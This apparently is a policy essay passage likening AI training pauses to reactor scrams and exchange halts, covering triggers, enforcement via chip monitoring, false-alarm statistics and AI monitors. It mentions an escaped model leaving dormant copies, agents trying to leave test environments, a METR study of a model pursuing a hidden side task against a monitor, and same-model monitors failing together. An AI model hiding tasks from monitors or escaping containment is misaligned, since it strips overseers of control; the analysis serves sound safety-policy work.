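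Nuclear plants avoid using "off-scale low", a reading below an instrument's range, as an emergency threshold. Likewise, a developer whose model has reached the top of a test can no longer use that test to measure further gains, and should have to find a harder one before continuing.

### Anticipating the limit

Neutrons don't multiply faster because a setpoint is near, but AI laboratories could create a magnet effect by rushing to train before a limit applies. They can also shift their effort to whatever the rule leaves out, which is the main objection to limits on perplexity.

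Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as the scale of training, so that developers could not use better algorithms to make up for the limits on scale. Officials would then have to decide which projects count as restricted research, a problem biologists also had with gain-of-function research.

Anthropic's rate threshold applies only if AI is plausibly the cause of the acceleration, so a company that had just bought many more chips could avoid it by attributing the acceleration to the chips. METR could reject that explanation at Anthropic because it saw internal data on training compute, and the published benchmarks alone would not have been enough.

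Before a share sale, a company may want investors to believe that its AI is speeding up research, but it may want regulators to believe the opposite when it nears a binding limit. Inspectors therefore need the underlying records as well as the company's summary.

Exchanges reduce the rush to trade before a halt by making the first halt short and setting the threshold for the next one well beyond it. An AI rule could likewise begin with an outside review and reserve a full stop for a much higher threshold, so that a laboratory would have little to gain by racing to avoid the review.

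### A paused laboratory keeps its models

Once the control rods are in, a reactor's chain reaction stays stopped, and no other reactor speeds up in response. A paused AI laboratory keeps its models, chips and staff's knowledge while its rivals carry on. Conitzer treats the decision to begin recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

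In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Amir (2026) doubts that anyone could enforce a joint pause. He writes that nuclear weapons programmes need rare materials and visible facilities, but "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." He describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that rival systems could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability.

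Inspectors may not need to examine the model, however, if they can find the chips. Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Frontier training takes thousands, which are hard to hide. Amir replies that within a year of Washington tightening its controls on advanced chips, a Chinese manufacturer was producing the kind the controls were meant to block. That is a reason to doubt export controls, but it doesn't show that a country that had agreed to inspections could hide a large data centre.

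Just as a reactor's designers have to plan for decay heat after a trip, an AI developer should decide beforehand whether staff may use existing models for research during a pause, and who will guard the weights. If the pause followed a model's escape, containing the model might not be enough. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices, so lifting the restrictions before removing those copies could recreate the original problem.

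### Too few stops to learn from

Reactor engineers have hundreds of scrams to study, but OpenAI has announced only two training pauses. Even if both were justified, two cases would be too few to rule out a high rate of false alarms. If 78% of such pauses were unnecessary, there would still be a 5% chance that the first two were both justified. A run of 30 justified pauses would be about that unlikely if only 10% of pauses were unnecessary.

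AI models also change quickly, so a record from this year's models might be a poor guide to next year's. People can also disagree about individual cases. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

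Developers can still test a proposed trigger on old data. They could take every model since GPT-4, calculate when the trigger would have tripped, and ask whether stopping then would have been worthwhile. SEC staff did something similar after the 1997 halt, when they counted earlier days on which the Dow had fallen as far. Such a test would show whether a trigger trips constantly or misses an obvious jump, but not how often it would miss a catastrophe, because the data contain none.

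Drills and near misses can fill some of the gap. Nuclear plants rehearse emergencies they have never had, and the NRC counts accident precursors because core damage is rare. AI companies could share their records of agents that tried to leave a test environment, including failed attempts.

### AI that monitors AI

Unlike a reactor's instruments, which don't improve as its power rises, AI monitors could improve along with the models they watch. They can also read far more of an agent's activity than human staff can. These advantages over the older cases could shorten the lag from weeks to seconds for some kinds of misbehaviour.

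The advantage lasts only while the monitor keeps up with the system it monitors. In an experiment by METR (2026), one model reviewed another's actions and flagged signs that it was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

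A company's strongest monitor may be a copy of the model it is watching, or a similar model with the same training. Both could then fail for the same reason, which is known as common-cause failure, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot would barely help. Reactor designers address this problem by measuring a second quantity. A developer could do something similar by combining an AI monitor with a simple limit on network connections or computing power that cuts off a job without needing a model to interpret it.
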